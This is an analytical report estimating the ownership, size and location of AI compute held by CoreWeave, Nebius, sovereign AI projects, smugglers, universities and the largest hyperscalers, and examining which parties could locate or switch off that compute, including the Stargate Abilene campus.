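Demand for running models close to users could keep medium sites growing. A shorter distance means less delay, but the saving is small for chatbots. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km of optical fiber, while a chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer, so a campus in Texas can serve users in New York without their noticing the distance. Voice assistants and robots would benefit more from nearby computers, as would customers whose data must stay in a particular country.

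The sites outside the United States fit this idea loosely. Nine of them were running in September, none above 300 MW, and five were below 100 MW. They include Waltham Cross, a CoreWeave site in Norway and a site in Sines, Portugal, that Microsoft uses. This is weak evidence, though, because the database includes smaller sites abroad by design.

Available electricity probably explains the location of more medium sites than closeness to users does. CoreWeave's 262 MW campus in Denton, Texas, took over buildings from a Bitcoin mine, and its 132 MW Helios site in the Texas Panhandle is also a former Bitcoin mine. The site in Ellendale, North Dakota, is far from most customers. A company that needs power quickly may choose several sites that can get 150 MW each rather than wait for one that can get a gigawatt.

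Companies will also have less reason to put all their chips on one giant campus if fast links let them train a model across several sites. Microsoft has connected Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, which together had 1.2 million H100e in September, more than Colossus 2 had at the time. A government would have to find every site in such a network to know how much compute a model was using.

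## Who holds the chips outside the largest companies

At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers, SpaceX and Chinese firms owned about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 4 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels the remaining 16 percent or so, about 3.2 million H100e, "Other". This category consists mostly of Nvidia chips and makes up about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it.

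CoreWeave and "Other" together hold the chips outside the largest companies, and their share may be growing. Nvidia said hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that its other customers led the growth. Nvidia has encouraged this by investing directly in neoclouds so that a few huge buyers don't dominate its market, according to Epoch AI.

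### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is a listed company, so it publishes figures that private neoclouds can keep to themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of its fleet starts with the power that each GPU needs. CoreWeave reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The difference gives:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 W per GPU

Nearly all the new GPUs were H100s or H200s, because Nvidia sold few others that year. Epoch AI gets almost the same figure, 1,454 W per GPU, from the specifications of H100 servers and their networking equipment. The match suggests that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power, since including cooling would make the figure per GPU a good deal higher.

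CoreWeave reported its power capacity for each quarter of 2025, but not its number of GPUs. Its capacity grew from 360 to 850 MW. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the delay before installation shrank from three months to about five weeks over the year. Including its share of the other equipment, a B200 needs an estimated 2,080 W and a B300 2,258 W. On those assumptions, the extra 490 MW powered about 247,000 GPUs, which brought the running fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

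CoreWeave also had chips waiting for power. Epoch AI estimates that the company was about to add 145 to 200 MW in early 2026 and had already bought the chips for roughly the first 40 percent of that capacity. Including these chips raises the total to 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts them as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals allow for only about 23,000. The 79,000 is probably in H100e, since 40 percent of the expected power would run about 31,000 new GPUs, which equal 79,000 H100e.

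CoreWeave's revenue is a fairly independent check on the estimate of its fleet. If CoreWeave had rented out its older GPUs at $2 an hour and its Blackwells at $3, with 80 percent in use, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The same method can update the estimate. CoreWeave (2026) reported 1.5 GW of active power at the end of June. It had more than 1.7 GW by the end of September and expected more than 1.85 GW by year-end, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). If all the capacity added in 2026 runs B300s, each new megawatt provides about 1,120 H100e.

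| Date | Active power (MW) | GPUs | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 360 | 250,000 | 249,000 |
| End of 2025 | 850 | 497,000 | 781,000 |
| End of September 2026 | 1,700 | about 870,000 | 1.73 million |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 1,850 | about 940,000 | 1.90 million |

In early December, CoreWeave therefore had about 1.9 million H100e running, or 5 percent of the world stock. This assumes it has kept its old chips, which seems right. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's older GPUs rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. It also reports that CoreWeave overspent its equipment budget by bringing deliveries forward, so the company may have another large batch of chips in storage.

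Most of CoreWeave's compute is probably in sites below 100 MW. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes 850 MW spread over 43 data centers, an average of 20 MW. By mid-2026 the company had 51 data centers averaging 29 MW, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. A few campuses are much larger than average. Denton and Helios in Texas had 394 MW between them in September, nearly a quarter of the company's power. Some of the other data centers may also be neighbors that would count as one site under Epoch AI's rules, which would raise the average site size.

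Those sites would be easy to find with CoreWeave's help. The company has to know where its GPUs are to rent them out, and some of its creditors have to know too, because it has borrowed billions of dollars against its equipment. Without its help, a searcher would have to find about 50 buildings, many of which belong to other firms.

The list of buildings will also get more international. CoreWeave has contracts for 4.6 GW of power, more than 1.3 GW of it outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. It hasn't said how much of the foreign capacity is running.

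CoreWeave's debts are another reason to track individual chips. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded more than 16 percent, which means investors see a serious risk of default. If it failed, its lenders might sell the GPUs to many smaller buyers, and a register that listed only companies and buildings would soon be out of date.

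### Nebius and the other neoclouds

Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is also listed but discloses less. It expected to have 220 MW of "connected" power at the end of 2025, according to Cunha's investment newsletter. At CoreWeave's ratio of compute to power, that is about 200,000 H100e. Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)* gives an end-of-2026 target of 800 MW to 1 GW, which could power 800,000 H100e or more.

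Nebius has probably not reached that level. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported data centre delays in November, and connected power may include halls without chips. Revenue gives a lower figure. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) puts Nebius's third-quarter revenue at $981 million, which was 27 percent of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion. If the two companies earn about the same per chip, Nebius had an average of 430,000 H100e running that quarter. Its revenue had grown by more than two-thirds since the second quarter, so 600,000 is a reasonable guess for December.

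There is less evidence on the next firms. Lambda's revenue is a small fraction of CoreWeave's, according to Epoch AI. Information on how many chips Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, itself owns isn't readily available. Nscale, a British company, has committed to supply Microsoft with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which would equal about 500,000 H100e and need some 450 MW. In July, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) still listed that commitment among projects that were announced or being installed. IREN, a Bitcoin miner that has moved into AI, had ordered 50,000 B300s. Voltage Park had 24,000 older Hopper GPUs running, using about 35 MW.

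CoreWeave cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If the estimate refers to compute at about the end of 2025, it puts a rough ceiling of 781,000 H100e on the 15 together. Without Nebius, the other 14 had less than 600,000, or about 40,000 each. Lambda and Crusoe are probably well above that average and most of the others below it.

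Epoch AI also judges that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute in "Other", which is hard to reconcile with this ceiling. A majority would be more than 1.6 million H100e, twice the ceiling that CoreWeave's comparison sets for the 15. Either the comparison used a different measure of size, or neoclouds in Asia and the Middle East, together with dozens of very small ones, hold as much as the 15 do.

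A neocloud of average size would need about 40 MW for its chips. It may rent several halls from data center landlords, where its machines can be hard to spot from outside because they look like any other tenant's. A small neocloud is still fairly easy to identify as a company, because it has to advertise. Researchers at Epoch AI used GPU rental marketplaces as one source for their older list of clusters. Tax authorities, landlords and Nvidia's distributors should also know who these firms are.

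### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e by the end of that year, and it shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so its 2025 sales were around 9 million H100e. A 15 percent share of those sales would give sovereign AI about 1.3 million H100e. The actual number may be slightly lower because hyperscalers get a discount, so other customers receive fewer chips per dollar.

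Epoch AI describes "sovereign AI" as a marketing term without a clear definition. In practice it covers only countries other than the United States, and neoclouds own many of the projects. Nvidia said its main sovereign AI customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Nebius is the most likely Dutch customer. If Nvidia classifies customers by their headquarters, it may count GPUs that Nebius installs in the United States as Dutch sovereign AI.

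Nvidia's list of countries omits the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea, which have some of the best-known national projects. Air Street Press, which publishes an annual report on AI, compiled a list of known clusters as of July 1, 2026. The table counts each operating Blackwell GPU on that list as 2.53 H100e.

| Region | Operating GPUs | Compute (H100e) | Announced or being installed |
|---|---|---|---|
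| Gulf | none named | – | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia: up to 600,000 |
| Europe | Mistral, France: 13,800; Deutsche Telekom, Munich: 10,000 | 60,000 | Stargate Norway: 100,000 |
| India | E2E Networks: 1,024 | 2,600 | – |
| Japan | SoftBank: 4,000 | 10,000 | – |
| South Korea | Naver: 4,000; SK Telecom: about 1,000 | 13,000 | National program: 260,000 |

Announcements can make sovereign capacity look larger than it is. The operating clusters add up to about 86,000 H100e, less than a tenth of the capacity of a large American campus such as Abilene, while HUMAIN's plan alone would come to 1.5 million. Among all the projects using Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems that Air Street Press tracks, sovereign or not, about 5 percent of the GPUs were running, 15 percent were being installed, and 80 percent had only been announced.

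The figure of 86,000 is certainly too low, however. Air Street Press relies on public disclosures and found only about 120,000 Blackwells running anywhere. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 2.5 million by October 2025, and that Abilene alone had about 100,000 by September 2025. Public disclosures miss many chips, so a cluster may well exist even if it is missing from the list.

The named projects still fall more than a million H100e short of the total implied by Nvidia's revenue. Some of the remaining chips were probably in transit or in storage, and many are presumably in the ordinary data centers of foreign neoclouds. Some may be outside the buyer's country, like the Emirati company G42's cluster in New York.

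Most of the named projects are modest in size. The Munich cluster would need a little over 20 MW and Mistral's about 30 MW. They are also very easy to find, because the governments and companies behind them want the publicity. Unannounced sovereign chips are as hard to find as any other neocloud's, and finding them would not settle whether a foreign government would let anyone switch them off.

### Companies that own their chips

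Tesla is the clearest case of a company that buys AI chips mainly for its own products. It told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025. Epoch AI takes this figure to cover all of Tesla's research and development, and thinks most or all of the chips are Nvidia GPUs. The finished models run mostly on computers in Tesla's cars, which aren't counted here because they don't use data center chips.

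Tesla didn't explain how it converts its chips to H100e, so its H100e figure is only as reliable as that conversion. Air Street Press puts Tesla's Cortex cluster at roughly 66,000 H100e. If those are H100s, they need about 97 MW, just below the threshold for a large site.

Anthropic is about to become a much larger owner. It has rented nearly all of its compute so far, but in late 2025 and early 2026 it ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW of compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. That would be 1.4 million H100e, not far below CoreWeave's fleet. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom has said how many chips have arrived. The chips are probably going to a few big campuses, so they should be easy to find.

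Much less is known about banks, carmakers and drug companies. Three kinds of evidence might help, and all of them are weak.

Hyperscalers account for just over half of Nvidia's data center revenue and sovereign AI for about 15 percent. The remaining share, roughly a third, is only a loose upper limit because it includes CoreWeave, SpaceX and every American neocloud.

Server makers' revenue indicates how many chips they sold but also gives little information about who has them now. Dell and Supermicro, for example, sell AI servers to companies of all kinds, including cloud firms. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers headquartered in Taiwan, probably in large part from the manufacturer Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from these customers ultimately comes from buyers in the United States and Europe. The estimate relies on purchase orders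 and other internal records that outsiders don't see.

Surveys of companies' own data centers are a poor guide to who holds AI chips because they count all kinds of computing. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that these "on-premises" facilities have 32 percent of the world's data center capacity, down from 56 percent in 2018, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Most of that capacity presumably runs payroll, databases and other ordinary software. If on-premises facilities also had 32 percent of AI compute, they would hold about 11.5 million H100e, several times as much as Epoch AI's figures allow for. The trend is more informative. On-premises capacity is growing again, partly because of GPUs, but Synergy expects its share to fall to 19 percent by 2031.

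Many companies that could afford to buy a cluster rent one instead. CoreWeave's customers include the trading firm Hudson River Trading, the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the machinery maker Caterpillar. So CoreWeave's total already includes part of the AI compute that finance and medicine use.

Such companies plausibly own a few hundred thousand H100e. A thousand companies with 25 eight-GPU H100 servers each would have 200,000. Each company would need about 0.3 MW, which fits in a server room or rented space in a larger data center. Satellite images would not reveal an installation that small, but the server maker's invoice would, unless the company had resold the machines.

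### Universities and public laboratories

Governments and universities used to own many of the world's most powerful computers, but companies have overtaken them by a wide margin. The public machines are still the best documented part of the tail, since their operators usually publish exact chip counts. These are among the largest:

| System | Country | Accelerators | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
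| Aurora | United States | 63,744 Intel Max | about 54,000 |
| El Capitan | United States | about 44,000 AMD MI300A | about 44,000 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10,800 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |

The two American machines belong to the Department of Energy. JUPITER is the largest system of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing program. All six machines together have about 144,000 H100e, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has.

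The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is not a reliable source for a worldwide total of AI compute because it measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations and AI hardly uses. JUPITER scores about 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) on the TOP500's test and has about 23,500 H100e. Aurora has a similar score but more than twice as many H100e. Japan's Fugaku scores 0.44 exaflops but has no H100e because it has no accelerators.

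At JUPITER's ratio, the 13.8 exaflops on the entire June 2025 list would equal about 325,000 H100e. That total includes company machines, such as Microsoft's Eagle, and many ordinary supercomputers, but it leaves out most of the giant AI clusters, whose owners never submit a score. The newest public machines will have raised the figure since. As an order of magnitude, it still shows that public laboratories have around 1 percent of the world's AI compute.

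One project at Argonne National Laboratory, which runs Aurora, could change this. The lab is getting two systems, Solstice and Equinox, with a combined 110,000 Blackwells. They would provide about 280,000 H100e, nearly twice as much as the six machines above, and would need more than 200 MW. In July, Air Street Press listed them among projects announced or under installation.

A university cluster is tiny by comparison. One with 300 H100s would need about 440 kW, just below the EU's reporting threshold. Five hundred such clusters would total 150,000 H100e, and universities' true total may be lower because much academic hardware is old. Air Street Press projects that AI papers published in 2026 will mention the A100 about 15,300 times and the H100 and H200 about 9,800 times. The A100 first shipped in 2020 and provides only about a third as much compute as an H100. Papers also mention the RTX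 4090, a gaming card, about 6,600 times.

National supercomputers are in well-known buildings and use between a few megawatts and about 40. University clusters are spread across departments, but universities buy their equipment through a central office, often with public grants. A government that asked would probably get a nearly complete list of both within weeks.

### Adding up the tail

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. It assumes that none of them came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they must be part of the remainder. Most seem to have gone through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered.

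The table compares the groups with the 3.2 million H100e in "Other" at the end of 2025. It leaves out CoreWeave, which Epoch AI lists separately, and Aurora and El Capitan, which don't use Nvidia chips.

| Group | H100e, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 0.2 million | Guidance on connected power |
| Next 14 neoclouds, US and Europe | 0.6 million | Ceiling from CoreWeave's comparison |
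| Other sovereign AI | 1.0 million | Nvidia's revenue, less 0.3 million for overlap with the neoclouds above |
| Smuggled to China | 0.7 million | Geometric middle of Epoch AI's range |
| Tesla | 0.1 million | Company disclosure |
| Universities and public laboratories | 0.2 million | Chip counts and the 500-university example |
| Everyone else | 0.4 million | What is left of the 3.2 million |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, so it is very sensitive to them. It has to cover banks, carmakers, drug companies and all the neoclouds not counted above. If smugglers moved only 300,000 H100e, it doubles to 0.8 million. If they moved 1.6 million, the named groups exceed the whole category by 0.5 million. The most likely reason for such an excess would be double counting, since a server that a Singaporean firm bought in the name of sovereign AI and then shipped to China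 would appear in two rows.

The sum therefore shows only that a category of this size is plausible, and can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate. Neoclouds and sovereign projects make up more than half of the sum, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that neoclouds may hold the majority.

If "Other" still held 16 percent of the world stock in December 2026, it had grown to about 5.8 million H100e. Adding CoreWeave's 1.9 million brings the total outside the largest companies to 7.7 million, or 21 percent of the world's operating compute. The next table scales up each group in proportion and splits its compute by site size. CoreWeave's split is based on its known campuses, and the split for other neoclouds assumes that they resemble CoreWeave. The splits for the remaining groups are based on judgment.

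| Group | Total (million H100e) | 100 MW or more | 1 to 100 MW | Below 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Other neoclouds and sovereign AI | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Smuggled to China | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tesla and everyone else | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Universities and public laboratories | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Whole tail | 7.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

The smuggled chips are the most uncertain entry, since nobody knows whether smuggling grew as fast as the market in 2026. Anthropic's TPUs are missing and could add up to 1.4 million H100e, mostly in the column for large sites.

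On these figures, about a fifth of the tail is in large sites and two-thirds is in sites of 1 to 100 MW. A register of every data center above 1 MW could reach most of that second group, because its owners are businesses with landlords, lenders and electricity bills. The exception is the 0.9 million H100e of smuggled chips in such sites, whose owners have good reason not to register them, at least with any body that shares its records with the United States.

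Server rooms below 1 MW hold about 0.9 million H100e, or 2.5 percent of the world stock. A 90 percent cut would leave 3.6 million H100e running. That could include every server room, even if this estimate were too low by a factor of three, but not the neoclouds as well.

The tail also holds 6 million of the roughly 14 million H100e in sites below 100 MW worldwide. The other 8 million must belong mostly to the hyperscalers and Chinese companies. A government could find the hyperscalers' share by writing to five firms.

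## How few firms own 90 percent of the compute

At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. CoreWeave and SpaceX brought the total to 78 percent. Reaching 90 percent would have taken several dozen more owners, because the next largest were much smaller.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Chip companies rarely name their buyers. Custom chips are still easy to assign to an owner, because Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centers. Epoch AI credits every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia has many customers, so Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia has told investors about them.

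| Quarter ending | Customers covered | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% |

The last row probably covers one more company than the rows above it. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia's finance chief said that the January 2026 figure covered the top five customers, which must include Meta, although it isn't a cloud provider. Epoch AI therefore thinks the five companies' share fell from around 60 percent earlier in 2025 to 53 percent. It also assumes that Nvidia's figures include chips bought through server makers such as Dell.

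Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the five. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. The research firm Omdia instead estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024: Microsoft 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sets of estimates and adjusts for Nvidia's sales outside data centers, which gives Microsoft 21 percent of data center revenue in 2024, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each.

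Those estimates are old for a market that almost tripled in 2025, so Epoch AI checks them against capital spending. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025. If it had still accounted for only 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, the share of its capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13 percent. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and says that the "vast majority" of its spending goes to equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounts for 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon also builds warehouses.

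Oracle's estimated share of 7 to 8 percent is consistent with the size of Stargate Abilene, its largest project. That share implies Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 by September. About half is a believable fraction for the main site of Oracle's largest cloud customer.

The last step is to turn revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less than neoclouds for the same servers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they get more chips for each dollar:

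Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, about 0.5, and d is the discount. The result is 1.03 to 1.06. Google shows how the pieces fit together. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Google's share of its revenue that year was about 9 percent:

13 million × 0.09 × 1.04 = 1.2 million H100e

Google's TPUs add 3.7 million, for a total of 4.9 million. Epoch AI's full model, which treats each year separately, gives 5.0 million.

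Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, it adds up the chips at the two Colossus sites, which mostly misses chips that have been delivered but aren't running. For China, it counts the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with export controls, Nvidia chips sold there before the controls, and every AI chip Huawei makes. For AMD's other chips, it extends Omdia's 2024 estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main model and Microsoft bought 30 percent. That is thin evidence for chips that make up a fifth of Meta's fleet, and Epoch AI's range for Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales is 30 to 60 percent.

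### The ranking at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025, when companies had bought about 20 million H100e.

| Owner | Compute (million H100e) | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 18% | 43% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% | 66% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 76% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 3% | 78% |

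Google ranks first because of its TPUs. With only its Nvidia chips, it would be barely ahead of Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 90 percent intervals of 4.3 to 5.9 million H100e for Google and 1.9 to 2.8 million for Meta. The ranking could easily have Amazon and Meta in the wrong order.

The intervals make the rest of the ranking look less certain than it is. A mistake about Nvidia's total sales would raise or lower every customer's estimate together, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out. Mistakes about how the five hyperscalers divide the chips don't affect the 71 percent. For example, Epoch AI is unsure whether Google and Amazon cut back on Nvidia chips in 2025 as they made more of their own. If they did, most of the chips they didn't buy probably went to the other three.

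A misreading of Nvidia's statements would matter more. If the "about 50 percent" for large cloud providers had always included Meta, the hyperscalers would own roughly 1.3 million fewer H100e, and their share would be 65 percent. The evidence against this reading is Nvidia's statement that other customers led its growth in the January 2026 quarter, which implies that the hyperscalers' share of its sales had fallen. If the figure had always included Meta, that share would have stayed the same or risen slightly.

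The table counts all chips sold, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and Meta had 1.7 million. Those are 21 percent and 11 percent of the 16 million operating worldwide. Google's share of operating chips is lower than its share of chips sold because so many of its chips were new.

### Why other published figures are lower

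In an early summary of the ownership data, Epoch AI wrote that the five hyperscalers controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Its current figures are 71 percent, up from 63 percent.

The difference comes from a correction on April 15, 2026. Epoch AI had credited Oracle with its Nvidia chips but failed to subtract them from "Other", so it counted about a million H100e twice. The hyperscalers' total stayed at 14.2 million H100e, which was 68 percent of the inflated world total of 21 million and is 71 percent of the corrected 20 million. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), now gives the share as "over 70%".

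A figure of about 60 percent, or "over 60 percent", can also be correct if it describes the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute in early 2024 or their share of Nvidia chips alone at the end of 2025. The Nvidia share is lower than 71 percent because it leaves out TPUs and Trainiums.

### After the seventh firm

Ninety percent of 20 million H100e is 18 million, and the seven largest owners had about 15.65 million. The gap of about 2.35 million is smaller than Amazon's fleet, but no company outside the seven is known to have owned enough to fill even a tenth of the gap.

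Chinese buyers are the largest group left, with just over 5 percent of the world's compute. Ownership charts often show them as one owner called "China", meaning companies based in China rather than the government. The group had about 1.1 million H100e, roughly 0.7 million of it from Huawei chips and most of the rest from Nvidia. Its members include Huawei, the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the three state-owned telecom companies, and many smaller firms and local computing centers.

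Epoch AI hasn't divided the Chinese total among the companies. Its site data for late 2026 give a partial indication, with 134,000 H100e for Huawei, 123,000 (tentatively) for ByteDance and 32,000 for Alibaba. If Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and the three telecom companies held four-fifths of the Chinese total at the end of 2025, they would have averaged about 125,000 H100e each, or 0.6 percent of the world's compute. Even a company with half the Chinese total would only have matched SpaceX.

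Nebius had about 200,000 H100e and Tesla had 120,000. The next 14 neoclouds averaged at most about 40,000. The next table uses that average for all the remaining owners.

| Owners added | Number | Compute (million H100e) | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven largest | 7 | 15.65 | 78% |
| Large Chinese buyers | 7 | 0.88 | 83% |
| Nebius and Tesla | 2 | 0.32 | 84% |
| Others averaging 40,000 H100e | 29 | 1.15 | 90% |
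| Total | 45 | 18.0 | 90% |

The last 29 owners together have only slightly more compute than Oracle. Their average size is the weakest assumption in the table, because the 14 neoclouds can supply at most half of what is needed and the rest has to come from cloud companies in Asia and the Middle East, national projects, laboratories and ordinary businesses, few of which publish chip counts. The total would be 36 firms if the remaining owners averaged 60,000 H100e, and 93 if they averaged 15,000.

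The count also depends on the share held by the seven largest owners. It rises by five firms of 40,000 H100e for each percentage point they lose, and falls by five for each point they gain. If Epoch AI has misread Nvidia's statements in the way described above, the count rises from 45 to about 78. A larger Chinese share could lower it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If Chinese firms owned that much and the same seven held four-fifths of it, 27 firms would be enough to reach 90 percent. That number is probably too low, because some of the extra chips are smuggled and may belong to small buyers.

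A reasonable range is therefore 30 to 100 firms, with 45 as a central estimate. Each company counts as one owner even if its chips are in dozens of buildings, so the number of sites would be far higher.

### Counting by user

Compute is less concentrated among the companies that use it than among those that own it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's operating compute. Its more detailed estimates from September are consistent with this. The last column below shows each of these as a share of an operating stock of 16 million H100e.

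| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90 percent interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 | – | 38% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI account for 3.5 million of the total, or 22 percent of the operating stock.

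The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Both figures probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

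Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure, so Epoch AI relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. A rival's estimate is weak evidence, and Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which would suggest that it had less compute. But Anthropic uses many Trainiums and TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and it may have added much of its capacity late in the year. New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e by then, and Anthropic also rented a lot of compute elsewhere.

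The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on how their parent companies divide up their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which includes business use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.57 million H100e

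Epoch AI describes the two percentages as significant guesswork. It assumes that about half of Meta's chips go to the lab and the rest mainly to choosing which posts and ads to show.

A government would probably write to Google and Meta as companies, not to their labs. Adding the two companies' other internal uses, about 0.7 million H100e at Google and 0.8 million at Meta, brings the five companies to 7.7 million, or 48 percent of the operating stock, while five owners hold 71 percent.

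The other half of the compute goes to Microsoft's and Amazon's own products, Chinese companies, smaller AI developers and the cloud companies' many other customers. Nobody has published a list of these users, and any list would change every day as customers start and stop renting. An order to a user might also achieve little, since the cloud company could rent the same chips to someone else.

### Who can switch off Stargate Abilene

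Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the Abilene campus. Oracle leases the buildings and is reportedly buying all of the chips. OpenAI, which uses the campus, doesn't appear to own any part of it. Stargate, the joint venture the campus is named after, doesn't appear to own any of it either, and seemed largely defunct by early 2026.

Each of these companies could stop something different. OpenAI can end its own jobs, which would leave a million H100e switched on and available to another customer. Oracle can shut down the servers, all at once or one cabinet at a time, and knows how many there are. The landlord presumably can't control the servers, but whoever runs the buildings can cut the electricity. That would stop every chip, though an abrupt cut could damage equipment and would probably break the lease.

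The order should therefore go to Oracle. Crusoe would be the backup if Oracle refused. It could also help confirm that Oracle had complied, since a building whose servers are off draws very little power.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows that the TPUs Anthropic was earlier reported to be buying from Broadcom legally belong to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal. It is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, buying more than 1 GW of TPU systems and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

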